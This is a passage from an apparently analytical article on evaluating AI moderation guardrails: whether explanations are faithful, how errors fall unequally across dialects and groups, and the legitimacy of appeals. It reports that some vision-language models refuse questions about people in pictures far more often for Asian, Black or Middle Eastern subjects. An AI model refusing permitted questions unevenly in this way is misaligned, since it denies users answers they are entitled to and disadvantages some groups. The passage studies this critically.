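If the probability is 0.10 with the exception and 0.85 without it, the effect is 0.75. Deleting the rule about injuries should have an effect close to zero.

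*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) ran a similar test on the content instead of the policy. Its text guard, ARBITER, quotes the passages that make a request unsafe. When the researchers deleted all of those passages, the average drop in the probability of "unsafe" ranged from 0.44 to 0.81. They take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But deleting the harmful words should make almost any competent classifier less likely to flag a request, so the drop needs to be compared with the effect of deleting other passages of the same length. With VLMs, researchers can edit the picture instead, an approach that *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

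Counterfactual tests can miss a rule that did matter. A photograph of a gun with a price tag breaks two of the forum's rules, so deleting either one leaves the verdict unchanged. Testers have to delete them separately and then together. A changed verdict also doesn't show that the model understood the rule. If a model allows a pistol in a gun shop's glass case because it mistakes the shop for a museum, deleting the museum exception will still change the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) therefore argues that a guard's rationale has to both apply the policy correctly and lead to the verdict.

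### Who bears the errors

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose that posts in one dialect make up 5% of a platform's allowed posts, and that a model wrongly flags 10% of them but only 1% of the others. The overall false-positive rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

Speakers of the dialect write one in twenty of the allowed posts but receive about a third of the wrongful flags. A random sample of 1,000 posts would include only about 50 of theirs, so researchers have to deliberately collect more to measure this disparity.

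Majumdar and colleagues didn't test for such bias. They point out that it could affect people who write posts or people whom harmful posts target, and that it could come from the model, the policy or the example decisions in the prompt.

*What Majority Labels Hide* describes models that had similar macro-F1 on Arabic text but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while smaller fine-tuned models could miss sexism that sounded like advice or praise. A platform that chose between them by F1 would be deciding, perhaps unknowingly, whether religious users or the women targeted by sexist posts bear more of the errors. Pooling the dialects also hid differences between them. Some false positives occurred because the prompt defined sexism more broadly than the annotators had.

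Wang and colleagues argue that VLMs converge on Western ideas of safety. Their evidence that the bias is Western comes mostly from individual memes, such as the Arabic one. *Multi3Hate* provides more direct evidence, because the models in that study usually agreed most with the American annotators.

VLMs can also refuse more often for some demographic groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) asked VLMs about the people in pictures. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. Four other models refused at most 2.2%. The questions were about demographics rather than moderation, so the gaps may not carry over. If they did, and a platform sent every refusal to a human reviewer, posts showing the groups with more refusals would wait longer for a decision.

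Unequal flagging rates alone don't prove bias, because groups may break the rules at different rates. Researchers should compare, across groups, the share of allowed posts wrongly flagged and the share of violations missed. They can also use matched pairs, changing the dialect of a post or the apparent ethnicity of the person pictured while keeping everything relevant to the policy the same. Unlike those error rates, matched pairs don't depend on human labels. If annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, a model that copies them will appear unbiased when scored against their labels.

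### Legitimacy, reasons and appeal

Huang argues that researchers give accuracy too much weight. No constitution or election gives platforms the authority to limit speech, so they have to justify that power to their users, and correct decisions are only part of the justification.

Huang's argument depends on distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. Easy cases have clear answers, and Huang wants platforms to decide them accurately, quickly and openly. A case is hard if the context is unclear, the rules are vague, two rules conflict, or a rule's wording works against its purpose. Reasonable people may never agree on the right answer in a hard case. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and 26 of them had dissenting opinions. For hard cases, Huang therefore puts more weight on good reasons and on users' chance to take part, including by appealing. The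 EU's Digital Services Act already gives users the right to an explanation and to an appeal.

Huang thinks language models are most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users take part. Huang considers their advantage in accuracy less important, because they are slow and expensive for easy cases and accuracy means less in hard ones.

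But legitimacy, reasons and appeals all depend on consistent accuracy. Sorting easy cases from hard ones is a classification task too, and a model can get it wrong with confidence. All six models agreed about the caffeine video, so a system that treated agreement as a sign of an easy case would never have sent it to a person. If a verdict is wrong, a fluent explanation may persuade the user not to appeal. Users who do appeal will argue against the wrong reason if the rule cited had no effect on the verdict.

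Appeals can't make up for a high error rate. Bluesky gets 1.41 billion posts a year. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the posts the policy allows would make almost 14 million mistakes a year. If users appealed 5% of them, reviewers would have nearly 700,000 extra cases, and the other 13 million mistakes would stand.

Huang accepts much of this, since the framework requires a fair distribution of errors and accuracy in easy cases, which are the great majority. The remaining disagreement is about hard cases, where scoring a model against a single label means little but its consistency can still be tested. For example, a model that allows a harsh joke about one politician should allow the same joke about another and give the same reason.

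A classifier can apply a rule consistently and still remove comments that should stay up. A model that removed every comment like "cowardly bot" would have followed Facebook's rules each time. On appeal, a body that could weigh those rules against the company's values decided that the comment should have stayed up. Unless the platform rewrites the rule, an accurate classifier will keep removing similar comments.
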